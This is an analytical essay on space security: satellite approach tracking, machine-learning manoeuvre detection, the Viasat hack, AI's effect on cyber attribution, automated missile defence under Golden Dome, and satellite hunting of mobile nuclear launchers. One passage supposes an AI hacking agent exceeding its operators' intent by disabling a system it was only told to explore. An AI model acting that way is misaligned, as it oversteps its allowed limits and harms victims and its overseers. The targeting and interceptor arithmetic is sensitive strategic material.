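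In the third case, trackers had to identify the object before they could assess its purpose. At 02:30 UTC on 22 June 2026, a New Zealand radar belonging to the tracking company LeoLabs detected an uncatalogued object near China's uncrewed spaceplane. SpaceNews' *Chinese spaceplane releases object into orbit, according to commercial space surveillance* (2026) reports that LeoLabs, after more observations, concluded with "high confidence" that the spaceplane had released it. McDowell dates the release to 21 June. By 1 July the object was manoeuvring under its own power, and LeoLabs later told Reuters that the object had looped around another Chinese satellite before heading back towards the spaceplane.

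China's foreign ministry had no information to offer on the spaceplane, though Xinhua had described the mission as testing reusable spacecraft for peaceful purposes. The spaceplane has released at least nine objects in all, according to *China's top-secret 'dragon' space plane just released another unidentified object over Earth* (Baker, 2026). SpaceNews reported LeoLabs data suggesting that on an earlier flight the spaceplane caught or docked with one of them two or three times. The new object could be an inspector, a practice target or part of a weapon. As The Space Review noted of an earlier flight, such manoeuvres prove China could build an orbital weapon but do not make the spaceplane one. The United States flies a similarly secret spaceplane, the X-37B, and says only that it is carrying out tests and experiments.

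Commercial repair craft will make such cases more common. On 21 July 2026 an American company launched a three-tonne vehicle with two robotic arms, designed to attach life-extending pods to geostationary satellites. Earlier that month NASA launched LINK, a craft meant to dock with one of its telescopes and push it to a higher orbit. By late July LINK had lost several of the wheels that control its pointing and was tumbling, according to Jonathan's Space Report. If a craft like this failed a few metres from another country's satellite and hit it, the satellite's owner would have to decide whether the collision was an accident without being able to examine the wreckage.

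### How software flags an unusual manoeuvre

The usual way to detect a manoeuvre is to predict where a satellite should be and compare this with where it is. This is difficult with public data. Buitrago Montenegro found that predictions for ICEYE-X36 could be off by about 0.3 km after six hours, 1 km after a day and 16 km after five days. A detector has to avoid flagging errors of this size as manoeuvres while still detecting a small engine burn.

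Machine-learning software can look for patterns that a fixed threshold would miss. In *PairWatch*, Kwon and Yoon (2026) trained a neural network to examine satellites in pairs, because an inspector's movements only make sense in relation to its target. Every hour for 14 days, the program calculates how fast the gap between two satellites is changing, their relative speed and the angle between their orbits. It leaves out the distance between them because an attacker can choose how far away to wait. The network tries to reconstruct this sequence, and the pair gets a high anomaly score if the reconstruction is poor. The network's design also helps it connect an approach with the later withdrawal, which is roughly its mirror image.

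Kwon and Yoon measured accuracy as the chance that a real approach gets a higher score than a harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. They compared PairWatch with several other methods, including LSTM-AD, an older kind of neural network:

| Test | PairWatch | LSTM-AD |
|---|---|---|
| All cases, real and simulated | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Real approaches against all harmless cases | 0.87 | 0.81 |
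| Real approaches against routine manoeuvres | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Real approaches against two German satellites in close formation | 0.60 | 0.60 |

LSTM-AD did best overall because it had learned to recognise quirks of the simulator that produced most of the test approaches. It did worse than PairWatch on real approaches. A government that tested its software mainly on simulated attacks could therefore choose the wrong program. A conventional detector that analysed one satellite at a time scored only 0.23 on real approaches.

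PairWatch's perfect score rests on only 11 real events, all involving Russian inspector satellites, and 82 harmless cases. Kwon and Yoon report that a single threshold still separated the two groups every time they resampled the data, but resampling two groups that don't overlap always gives this result, so it adds no evidence. With no false alarms in 82 cases, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). At that rate, each scan of the 60,000 pairs that Kwon and Yoon propose to check in low orbit would produce more than 2,000 false alarms. The 14-day windows also include the withdrawal, so the scores do not show how early the program would have given a warning.

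The German satellites TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X show why a flag is not evidence of intent. They map the Earth together, coming within about 120 metres of each other, and their relative motion looks much like an inspection. Kwon and Yoon acknowledge that only the purpose would differ, and that it is "absent from the kinematic stream", meaning the movement data.

Another of their results supports the same point, although they present it as a success. They gave the program data on the Chinese satellite that towed away a dead navigation satellite in 2022, and it gave this case a higher score than every ordinary harmless one. The program correctly recognised a deliberate approach, but it was wrong as a detector of hostile behaviour, because China was removing its own satellite. An analyst who knew who owned the satellites would have seen at once that the approach was not hostile.

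### Whether better tracking calms a crisis

One view is that better tracking makes a crisis safer because governments have less to guess about. The October encounter gives this some support. Kosmos 2612 had matched its target's orbit in May, and *Russian Satellite's Unprecedented Shadowing Of A Very Particular Radar Imaging Satellite* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) describes weeks of highly unusual manoeuvring before the approach. Anyone watching closely had time to warn the operator, and could later see the Russian craft leave. Gaps in tracking can also cause alarm, because in a crisis a missing satellite would worry commanders more than one they could see. At the start of August 2026, according to McDowell, American trackers had not yet found two newly launched Chinese relay satellites in their final orbits.

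The opposing view is that better tracking produces more suspicious events than anyone can explain. In November 2026, for example, two Chinese satellites, Shiyan-32 02 and 03, held a close formation for an extended period, which few people outside government would have noticed years ago. Integrity Flash's *CHINA PRACTICES SUSTAINED RENDEZVOUS OPERATIONS IN A STARLINK-DOMINATED ORBIT* (2026) interprets this as practice for inspecting, shadowing, servicing or engaging another spacecraft, purposes that range from helpful to hostile.

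Both views can be right, depending on how many of the detected events somebody can explain. Let *N* be the number of unusual manoeuvres in a month, *d* the share that trackers detect and *e* the share of those that they can explain. The number of unexplained events on a commander's desk is then

*U* = *N* × *d* × (1 − *e*).

Suppose there are 100 such manoeuvres. If poor tracking detects 10 and explains none, the commander has 10 unexplained manoeuvres to worry about. If excellent tracking detects all 100 and explains 80, the commander knows far more but has 20 to worry about. With all 100 detected, trackers would have to explain more than 90 to leave fewer than 10 unexplained.

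AI raises *d* easily, since software can examine every pair of satellites several times a day. It can also raise *e* by recognising routine station-keeping, but explaining the remaining cases requires knowing someone else's plans. In those cases, a short notice from the satellite's owner would help more than a better classifier, if the other side believed it. On this evidence, better tracking is more likely to calm a crisis over what happened or who moved than one over why it happened.

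### The Viasat attack

Cyber attacks are harder to trace than close approaches because the attacker leaves nothing in orbit to track. The best-known case is the attack on Viasat, an American company whose KA-SAT satellite provided internet access across Europe and to Ukraine's armed forces. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's invasion, hackers broke into the network that managed the service and sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of modems.

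The attack also cut off internet access for households in several other European countries, and a German manufacturer lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, though they continued to generate power. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. It remains unclear how much the attack hurt Ukraine's army. A senior Ukrainian official, Victor Zhora, first described a huge loss of communications but later said that the army had relied mainly on other links.

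Viasat's engineers realised within days that they were dealing with an attack, and the company published a technical account on 30 March. The European Union, Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia on 10 May, 75 days after the attack. American officials were already telling reporters by late March that Russian military intelligence was responsible, so part of the delay was political. Allies had to agree on what to say and how much evidence to reveal.

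The suspect and the purpose were obvious in this case because the attack hit Ukraine's communications an hour before an invasion. The same outage during a tense but peaceful week would have been much harder to interpret, and a government deciding whether to put its forces on alert could not wait 75 days and would have to act on suspicion.

The spillover also makes intentions harder to judge. Germany was not a party to the war, and its turbines were almost certainly not the target. Berlin could treat the loss as a side effect because the intended target was clear and the harm was small. If an attack on a shared network cut off a nuclear power's military communications by mistake, that country's leaders would have less reason to assume the damage was accidental.

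### What AI hacking does to attribution

AI systems became much better at breaking into computer networks during 2026, and the strongest can now carry out long intrusions with little human help. Satellite networks are exposed to these intrusions because their ground stations, modems and control centres run on ordinary computers, many of them connected to the internet.

Investigators have often reasoned that only a few governments had the skill to carry out a difficult intrusion. That argument weakens once a small state or a criminal group can get similar skill from AI software, which lengthens the list of suspects. Motive still matters. Most criminals gain nothing by disabling a warning satellite's ground station, but a third country that wanted two rivals to fight might benefit.

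AI also makes some technical clues less reliable. After the Viasat attack, researchers at the security company SentinelOne noticed similarities between the program that wiped the modems and earlier software that American authorities had linked to Russia. If such a resemblance were 20 times as likely when the suspect is guilty as when someone else is, an investigator who started with even odds would become 95 per cent sure of the suspect's guilt. If AI made imitation so easy that the resemblance was only twice as likely, the same investigator would be 67 per cent sure. An attacker's working hours and spelling mistakes are also weaker evidence when software writes the code and messages.

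Defenders can also use AI to search records of network activity much faster than people can, which might shorten the weeks investigators need to establish what happened. AI helps less in proving who gave the order. For that, governments depend largely on intercepted messages, informants and access to the attacker's computers, none of which they like to reveal. A government could therefore be certain about an attack and still fail to convince its allies or the accused.

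Intent may be the hardest thing to establish. A spy who wants to read a satellite operator's messages and a saboteur who wants to shut the network down may break in using the same methods and look identical until one of them acts. An AI agent might also do more than its operators intended, for example by disabling a system it was only supposed to explore. The government behind it could then truthfully deny ordering an attack, but the victim would have little reason to believe the denial.

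## Speed of decision and delegation to machines

Investigators may need months to learn who disabled a satellite, but some defences work only if they start within minutes or seconds. The fear is that armed forces will hand these defences to software, and that two rivals' software will then start fighting before either government understands what is happening. The editors' introduction to *Defense Dossier* (Schneider, Sokolski and colleagues, 2026), a journal of the American Foreign Policy Council, lists the shrinking of decision time by AI and hypersonic weapons among the pressures now changing American nuclear strategy. For space, the argument runs:

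1. Attacks in space leave the defender little time.
2. People are too slow to respond in that time.
3. Defenders therefore let machines respond without asking.
4. Two such machines, reacting to each other, can escalate a clash before anyone intervenes.

### How much time an attack leaves

The claim about time is true of some attacks and false of others. These figures are approximate and follow mostly from orbital mechanics:

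| Threat | Time before it takes effect | What the defender can do |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming or a laser | None | Change frequency or close a shutter once it has begun |
| Missile against a satellite in low orbit | About 5 to 15 minutes | Move the satellite, if the warning comes quickly |
| Missile against a geostationary satellite | About four hours or more | Consult, telephone the attacker, move the satellite |
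| Approach by another satellite | Hours to weeks | Track it, protest, move away |
| Shot from a satellite already nearby | Seconds to minutes | Very little |

Jamming and laser attacks leave no time for a human decision, but the best immediate responses are harmless. A satellite can follow a preset rule to switch frequency or close its camera shutter, and nobody needs to decide within seconds whether to retaliate.

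The argument for delegating decisions to machines is strongest when a missile is aimed at a satellite in low orbit. With five minutes before impact, a three-tonne satellite with a 500-newton engine could move about 7.5 km from its expected position if it fired the engine at once. If a commander spent two of those minutes deciding, it would move only 2.7 km, because the distance grows with the square of the time the engine fires. A homing interceptor can correct for some of this movement, so the delay might determine whether the satellite survives. But a 300 kg satellite with a 0.1-newton electric thruster would move only 15 metres in the full five minutes, so a faster decision would not save it.

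An attack on a geostationary satellite, such as one that warns of missiles, would normally take hours to arrive, but a weapon already waiting nearby could strike much sooner. Kosmos 2612 matched its target's orbit five months before it closed in. At 10 metres per second, a craft 1 km away could hit its target in 100 seconds. The defender would therefore have plenty of time before the other side's intentions became clear, but almost none to respond afterwards.

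### Evasion, jamming and destruction

Militaries distinguish three degrees of delegation. A person "in the loop" approves each action, a person "on the loop" can cancel an action the machine has started, and a person "out of the loop" only sets the rules beforehand. The power to cancel is of little use if the action takes ten seconds and the operator needs twenty to understand it.

What the machine may do matters at least as much as how closely a person supervises it:

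| Delegated action | Cost of a mistake | When speed matters |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Wasted fuel, a gap in service, perhaps a collision | When a missile is minutes away |
| Jamming | Interference with bystanders, and a signal the opponent may read as the start of an attack | When the satellite's work cannot wait |
| Destruction | A permanent loss, probably debris, possibly a war | Only when the target is about to do serious damage |

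Evasion is the easiest decision to delegate to machines. Some commercial satellites already dodge debris automatically. Machine-learned controllers for spacecraft are still experimental, but a written rule is often enough. An enemy could exploit that rule by faking threats, either to make a satellite run out of fuel or to make an early-warning satellite turn away at a chosen moment.

Automatic jamming is riskier because it affects other people. A jammer that responds to interference might block a neutral country's signals, or mistake a faulty transmitter for an attack. Its owner can switch it off, but by then the other side may have put its forces on alert.

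Automatic destruction is much harder to justify. A guard satellite programmed to shoot anything that came within 1 km would have fired on Kosmos 2612, which left without doing any known damage. It would also fire on a repair craft that had gone out of control. A close approach usually takes hours or weeks, so a commander has time to decide whether to shoot.

### Why an interceptor in orbit cannot wait

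Requiring a person to approve every shot would be hardest with Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence. Its orbital interceptors would attack missiles during the boost phase, while the engines are burning and each missile is a single, bright target. Once the engines stop, the missile releases a small warhead, perhaps with decoys that the defender has to distinguish from it.

The boost phase is short. Lamb (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal*, puts it at about three minutes, compared with 20 to 30 for the warhead's flight through space. Lamb also chaired the study behind the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), which works out the timing for two North Korean missiles:

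| Seconds after launch | Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the missile | 45 | 30 |
| Computers know where to aim | 65 | 45 |
| Last useful moment to hit it | 285 | 165 |
| Engines stop | 289 | About 170 |

An interceptor has at most 220 seconds to reach the liquid-fuel missile and 120 to reach the solid-fuel one. Defending Alaska and the northern cities would leave even less time. Any time a person spends deciding leaves less for the interceptor's flight, so the study concludes that a system that does not allow for this delay must fire "almost automatically".

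A government can buy decision time by putting more interceptors in orbit, so that one is always closer to the launch site. The study estimates how many it would need:

| Missiles launched together | No time to decide | 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Four Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

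A simple calculation shows why the numbers rise so steeply. The study's interceptor accelerates at ten times the Earth's gravity to 4 km per second, which takes about 40 seconds. During those seconds it averages half its final speed, so it loses the equivalent of 20 seconds at full speed. If *t* is the flight time in seconds, its reach in kilometres is roughly

*R* = 4(*t* − 20).

That gives a reach of 800 km against the liquid-fuel missile and 400 km against the solid-fuel one. Each interceptor covers a circle whose area is proportional to *R*², so half the reach requires four times as many interceptors, which matches the study's figures of 4,000 and 16,000. Thirty seconds of decision time cuts the two distances to 680 and 280 km, which raises the number needed by a factor of (800/680)² ≈ 1.4 for liquid fuel and (400/280)² ≈ 2.0 for solid fuel. The study's own factors are about 1.4 and 2.25.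 The formula is crude (the study puts the reach against the Hwasong-15 at about 1,000 km, not 800), but it shows why a pause increases the number of interceptors needed by a larger factor when the missile burns quickly.

The real numbers could be higher, because the study assumes that every interceptor works and that the enemy uses no countermeasures. It also leaves out the larger and more advanced Russian and Chinese forces. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) argue in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* that both countries could easily adopt highly effective countermeasures. Missiles that burned for less time would also leave less time for a human decision.

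Faster missile tracking and cheaper launches could help people keep control. The study suggests that better sensors and machine learning might determine a missile's path sooner, though nobody has measured by how much. If software saved ten seconds, a commander could use them to decide. Cheaper launches would make a larger constellation more affordable. The study estimated the cost of 5,500 interceptors at $100 billion to $180 billion using figures from 2012, and says lower launch costs might reduce this by a factor of ten or more. But officials might prefer to spend any savings on stopping more missiles.

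Even 30 seconds is only enough to confirm what the screen shows, not to find out whether a launch is a test, a space mission or a decoy rocket. A mistaken interception would be far less terrible than a mistaken nuclear launch, but it could destroy another country's rocket and perhaps kill its crew. Intercepting a real attack also carries risks. According to the study, a warhead might survive and fall short of its target, which for a North Korean missile could mean an explosion in China or Russia.

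### Golden Dome in late 2026

The constellation does not exist yet (Scoles, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, announced in August that 12 contractors had passed ground tests of interceptor components. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), flight tests will begin in 2027. The first stage of the programme, due in 2028, will mainly connect existing defences, and the second, due in 2035, will add newer technology.

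The Pentagon has disclosed little about Golden Dome's command software. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests examined the links between sensors and weapons, and that nine companies are guiding development of the network. By November the system had been through several tests and "passed with flying colors", according to the programme's deputy director, but DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) notes that details are scarce. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that military leaders see a key role for AI in command and control. In September the Pentagon was also looking for AI to make sense of confusing missile data, according to Peck's *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). An AI that sorts radar tracks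 for an operator is much less worrying than one that fires weapons, and the public evidence does not establish how much authority the Pentagon will give AI.

The cost is also in dispute. Guetlein puts it at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would meet all of Trump's original aims. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that more than 60 per cent of that would pay for 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which could engage only ten targets at once. Air resistance would bring the interceptors down within about five years, so they would need replacing. Tom Karako, a missile-defence specialist quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), objects that the CBO had to assume how many interceptors the design includes. The Pentagon had refused to brief the CBO on it.

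Funding may determine Golden Dome's future before engineering does. A Senate committee wants to replace most of the one-off funding the Pentagon requested for 2027 with a smaller sum in the regular budget. Waterman (2026), in *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*, reports a warning that cost, party disputes and the project's association with Trump could end it.

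Guetlein said in September that the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with more automation as a threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme but ask who would decide that the threat had accelerated, and what would happen if an enemy learned how to trigger the increase in automation. They also complain that the contracts awarded so far pay for interceptors and launches but not for the rules that connect a sensor to a weapon.

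Three days later, Guetlein said that one of the programme's priorities was to defend against a "decapitation" attack, a surprise strike on the country's leaders. Such an attack might come in peacetime, when his plan requires a person to approve every shot. The Pentagon could keep the orbital interceptors on automatic all the time, accept that they may miss a surprise attack, or pay for enough of them to give an operator half a minute to decide. The 2028 stage can largely avoid this choice, because existing American defences against long-range missiles intercept the warhead later in its flight.

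### What happened in the flash crash

The usual evidence that automatic systems can run out of control comes from finance. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. A trader had started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future value of 500 large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

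High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts that the selling program sold, and resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, and the selling program sold faster because it was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume. If each contract it sold led to more than about 11 trades in the next minute, its own sales would be enough to make it sell faster, because 9 per cent of 11 is about one. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes.

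At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's software automatically stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that buyers then returned and prices rose, even though the original program kept selling until 2:51. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but an advisory committee to the regulators also thought the pause had worked well.

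The crash did not require AI or a malfunction. The selling program followed its instructions, which set no price limit, and the danger came from how other programs reacted to it. Testing each program separately might not have exposed that danger.

### Whether weapons could do the same

Two military systems could form a similar loop. Suppose side A answers each hostile act with one *a* times as strong, and side B answers with one *b* times as strong. Each full round then multiplies the strength by *ab*, so the clash dies down if *ab* is less than 1 and grows if it is more than 1. If both sides respond with 1.2 times the force they receive, each round multiplies it by 1.44, and after ten rounds it has grown about 38 times. Faster responses do not affect whether the clash grows, but they leave people less time to stop it. Machines that take two seconds per round would reach the 38-fold increase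 in 20 seconds, while governments that take a day per round would reach it in ten days.

A runaway exchange between automatic systems is most likely in jamming. Jammers act immediately, do not run out of ammunition and can respond to each other many times a minute. Two automatic systems might keep raising their power or blocking more frequencies until they disrupted links that neither side had meant to affect, perhaps including some used by nuclear forces. Missiles and manoeuvring satellites are unlikely to produce such an exchange, because each side has a limited number and they take minutes or longer to arrive. Orbital interceptors fall in between, because they are fast but only a few can reach any one place at a given time.

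The analogy has other weaknesses. All E-Mini trades passed through one exchange, which could halt all trading in them, but no neutral operator can suspend a war in space. Buyers came back because low prices offered a profit, whereas an enemy might use a pause to reload. Exchanges can also cancel mistaken trades, but nobody can restore a shattered satellite. On the other hand, commanders have a strong reason to avoid nuclear war, and they can choose not to connect a weapon to an automatic trigger.

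Of the argument's four claims, the claim that two countries' automatic weapons could escalate a conflict on their own has the weakest evidence. There is no known case of this happening. The flash crash shows that interacting programs can produce a result nobody intended, but it can't be used to estimate how often this would happen between armed forces.

### Pressure on the people who still decide

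Fast conventional systems could make nuclear war more likely even if they remain under control. In a June 2025 SIPRI paper, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer argue that military AI outside nuclear forces could shorten the time leaders have to decide in a crisis, which makes misjudgement and overreaction more likely. They also warn that decision-support systems, which sort information or recommend actions, can bias leaders towards acting when nobody can see the reasons for a recommendation. Their third concern is autonomous conventional weapons that could threaten an opponent's second-strike force.

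If software let one side disable 20 satellites in ten minutes instead of a day, the other side's leaders could lose the chance to negotiate after the first few were disabled. They might have to decide what to do about their nuclear forces without knowing whether more attacks were coming.

Chernavskikh and Palayer expect the risk to vary between countries. The United States and Russia keep some nuclear weapons ready to launch within minutes, so a mistake there could have consequences sooner. China usually keeps its warheads in storage in peacetime, so it would take longer to launch, and it may require a group of leaders to authorise their use. They also expect the main second-strike forces of technologically advanced states to remain survivable in the near term, which should reduce the pressure on those states' leaders to fire early.

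The paper analyses how escalation might happen but does not measure how much AI shortens decision times. It describes the subject as relatively underexplored. It recommends that several people authorise any nuclear use, that operators check information against other sources, and that governments use hotlines and advance notifications. Requiring several people to authorise nuclear use would slow the most dangerous decision, but it would not slow a conventional battle in orbit.

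### Rules, reversible actions and pauses

One reply to this argument is that people can make the decision earlier. Gopalaswamy and Dant want officials to write the rules for orbital interceptors in advance and rehearse them. Their model is Israel's civil-defence command, which can sound sirens seconds after a radar detects a rocket, without asking anyone. However, Israel has refined its rules over thousands of real launches, and a false siren only sends people to shelters for a few minutes. Rules for interceptors would rest mostly on simulations, and a mistake could destroy a foreign rocket. The 1995 Norwegian rocket also shows how easily officials can fail to anticipate a harmless launch when they write such rules.

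Commanders can also require machines to try reversible actions first. A threatened satellite might move away, then jam the approaching craft's sensors, and leave any decision to destroy the craft to a person. This method suits close approaches, which usually leave time for each step. It would not work against a missile in its boost phase, because no reversible action is likely to stop the missile. The method could also fail against a well-prepared attacker whose weapon needs no signal from the ground and is already too close to avoid.

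The flash crash suggests a third safeguard, an automatic pause. By the formula above, a five-second pause before firing would require about 5 per cent more interceptors against the liquid-fuel missile and 11 per cent more against the solid-fuel one. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that, after the crash, members of the regulators' advisory committee warned that five seconds might be too short when major news broke. Military commanders would almost certainly need longer, but software could use the five seconds to check the launch against a second, independent sensor.

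A limit on the number of shots may therefore be more useful than a pause. The software could engage up to, say, ten missiles and then stop until a person approved more. A country could adopt this limit without a treaty, and it would restrict the response to a false alarm. It would weaken the defence against a very large attack, but the constellation in the CBO's estimate could engage only ten missiles at once anyway.

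## Finding hidden nuclear forces from space

A country that can retaliate after any attack has less reason to fire first in a crisis. To keep that ability, Russia and China rely heavily on weapons that are hard to target because they are hidden, such as submarines and missiles on large trucks that can leave their bases and keep moving. Cheap satellites, and software that analyzes their images, might take that protection away, and a country that feared this would have a reason to attack the satellites.

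### The case that hiding no longer works

Governments protect nuclear weapons by putting them in hardened silos, by hiding them, or by owning so many that some will survive. Lieber and Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that all three methods are failing. Missiles have become accurate enough to destroy silos, sensors are getting better at finding hidden weapons, and arsenals are much smaller than in the Cold War.

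Their evidence is strongest for silos. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of their article, puts the chance that one warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo at about 9 per cent in 1985 and 90 per cent in 2017. In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, Press (2023) says the chance rose from 79 to 96 per cent for two warheads from a land-based Minuteman III missile. At the higher figure, firing two warheads at each of 200 silos would still leave about eight intact. A third warhead at each would reduce that to one or two, if each shot succeeds or fails independently. Planners used to avoid a third warhead because the earlier explosions might destroy it, but Press thinks better accuracy has largely removed this problem.

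The evidence on mobile launchers is less direct. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press argue that the United States could now do better, with radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster processing. Press adds that sceptics tend to test one sensor at a time, whereas a real hunt would combine many and draw on years of watching where crews drive, stop and use their radios. He admits only a few offices in the Pentagon can measure how well this works.

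Gottemoeller (2021) also warns, in *The Standstill Conundrum*, that even mobile missiles and submarines may become vulnerable to detection and targeting. She negotiated the last major nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, so she is unlikely to favor disarming strikes.

### From a photograph to a strike

To destroy a launcher that has left its base, an attacker has to detect it, identify it, track it, pass its position to a weapon and hit it. AI helps much more with some of these steps than others.

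Cameras are a poor way to detect launchers, because they need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) estimate in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that both conditions hold for about 30 per cent of all hours over land. In a year of weather data for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, all four were visible at once less than 1 per cent of the time.

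Radar avoids both problems, but it used to be too expensive. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that watching an area 75 per cent of the time, in enough detail to pick out objects a metre across, would take 88 radar satellites at about $1 billion each. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. However, Fetter and Sankaran note that these small satellites each cover only about a hundredth of the area that one of the larger satellites would. A hundred of them would cost $500 million to $1 billion, so the price of covering a given area has fallen much less than the price of a satellite.

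Identification is the task that suits AI best, partly because training examples are easy to find. For example, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani noted in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that China parades its launchers through Beijing. But lorries far outnumber launchers. If a country has 300,000 lorries and a classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000, it will produce 300 false targets alongside perhaps 100 real ones.

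Following a launcher is harder than finding it once. Radar can detect moving vehicles by the change in frequency of the signal they reflect. From orbit this change is relatively tiny, because the satellite moves at about 7,500 metres per second and the launcher at about 11. A launcher that parks also disappears from this kind of radar, so imaging radar has to find it again. Software then has to work out whether a truck leaving a tunnel is the one that went in. In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis, MacDonald simulated such a system and found that it would need at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars.

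The US Space Force is working to use satellites to track threats in real time and send their exact positions to weapons on land, at sea and in the air, according to AFCEA's *Warning Systems Enabled by Medium-Earth Orbit Are Crucial*. American nuclear missiles cannot use such updates because they accept no information after launch. Their designers feared that an enemy might jam the link or send false coordinates. One expert told Press that if enemy missiles took updates in flight, "we'd be in there in a minute".

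### How far a launcher can drive

Suppose a launcher travels at speed *v* and a satellite last saw it *t* hours ago. If it could have gone in any direction, it is somewhere in a circle of area

*A* = π(*vt*)².

A launcher moving at 40 km/h could be anywhere in a circle of about 5,000 square kilometres an hour after it was last seen, but only about 35 square kilometres after five minutes. Seeing it 12 times as often makes the search area 144 times smaller. This is the main reason to think that large satellite constellations and fast software could make launchers easier to find.

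But the launcher keeps moving while the missile is in the air. A long-range missile takes 20 to 40 minutes to arrive and cannot change its target, so the attacker has to cover everywhere the launcher might have gone. The table assumes, for illustration, that one nuclear warhead disables any launcher within an area of 30 square kilometres and that the explosions do not overlap.

| Last sighting before the missile is fired | Flight time | Area to cover (square km) | Warheads per launcher |
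|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 11,300 | 377 |
| 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 1,710 | 57 |
| None, seen at the moment of firing | 30 minutes | 1,260 | 42 |
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 310 | 10 |

Sighting launchers every five minutes instead of every hour reduces the number of warheads needed per launcher by 320, but perfect tracking would reduce it by only 15 more. After that, the number depends on the missile's flight time, which image-reading software cannot shorten. By Fetter and Sankaran's figures, hypersonic gliders would arrive only three to six minutes sooner than ordinary missiles. Firing from a submarine close to the coast could cut the flight to ten minutes, though the missiles might not reach launchers deep inland that quickly.

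Real launchers cannot drive in every direction. One confined to a single road could be anywhere along about 47 km of it after 35 minutes, and eight warheads would cover that stretch. Fetter and Sankaran similarly estimate that it would take several to a dozen warheads for a launcher on one road, and at least several dozen for one that can choose between roads or leave them. If each launcher required 57 warheads, 100 launchers would require 5,700, more than three times as many as the United States had deployed in 2025.

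A weapon that could find its target on arrival, such as a drone already circling nearby or a missile that accepted new coordinates in flight, would need only one warhead, perhaps a conventional one. But drones would have to survive over enemy territory, and updates in flight would bring back the risk of false coordinates. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that an attacker would need either a very large barrage or large numbers of new long-range missiles.

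### The chance of destroying every launcher

Even excellent odds against each launcher are poor odds against all of them. If an attacker destroys each of *n* launchers with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − *q*ⁿ.

If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. On average one launcher survives, and its missile could destroy a city. To reduce the chance of any launcher surviving to 10 per cent, the attacker would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one.

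The 99 per cent must also apply to the whole chain from detection to strike. If each of the five steps works 99 per cent of the time, the attacker destroys only about 95 per cent of the launchers and five survive. To reach 99 per cent overall, each step would have to work about 99.8 per cent of the time.

Independence is a strong assumption, and dropping it can make complete success more likely but failure worse. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a shared fault, such as a jammed radar band or an unfamiliar kind of camouflage, saves half the launchers, and that otherwise the attack destroys them all. The average number of survivors is still one, but the chance that any survive falls from 63 to 2 per cent. An attacker might find that tempting, although the rare failure would leave about 50 launchers instead of one.

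An attacker would struggle to establish that the chance of a shared fault is 2 per cent and not 30. Nobody can rehearse a strike on another country's entire nuclear force, so the attacker would have to estimate the figure from simulations, which would include only the faults their designers had thought of. Lalwani asks whether a president would accept, without question, an AI system's report that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

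Better software cannot fix a shortage of weapons. If an attacker can strike only 90 of 100 launchers, at least ten survive even if it knows where they all are. Decoys make the shortage worse. If 300 convincing decoys accompany the 100 launchers and the attacker can strike 200 targets, about half the launchers escape attack.

Theorists have long disagreed about how much a few surviving nuclear weapons matter. Press describes one group that thinks even a small chance of retaliation deters nearly everyone, and another that thinks deterrence must also hold against a desperate leader in the middle of a war. He observes that almost all nuclear powers have sided with the second group when designing their own forces.

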